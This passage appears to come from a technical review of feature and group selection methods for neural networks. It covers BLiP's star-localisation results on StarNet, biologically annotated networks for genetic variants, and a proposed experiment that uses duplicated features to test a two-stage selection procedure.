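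Spector and Janson applied BLiP to StarNet, a neural network that other researchers had already trained. StarNet takes a telescope image and produces a posterior distribution for the positions of the stars. BLiP turned samples from that posterior into small circles, each likely to contain a star. When Spector and Janson checked the circles against sharper images from the Hubble telescope, the share without a star stayed close to the chosen limit. The experiment supports the grouping method, but the groups were patches of sky, and they didn't examine which pixels StarNet relied on.

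*Multi-scale inference of genetic trait architecture using biologically annotated neural networks* comes closer. Its networks take genetic variants as inputs, and each hidden unit receives only the variants in one set, such as those in a gene. Sparse priors on the weights give an inclusion probability for each variant and another for each set. Researchers have to choose the sets in advance, so they can't use the method to find out which features are interchangeable. They also have to train a new network with this structure.

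The tests of group selection on linear models support one stage of the combined procedure, and the permutation experiments on trained networks support the other. To test both stages together, researchers could add near copies of important features to a data set and train several networks, each with the first-layer weights of some copies fixed at zero. They would then know which copies each network can't use, and could count how often the procedure identified those copies.
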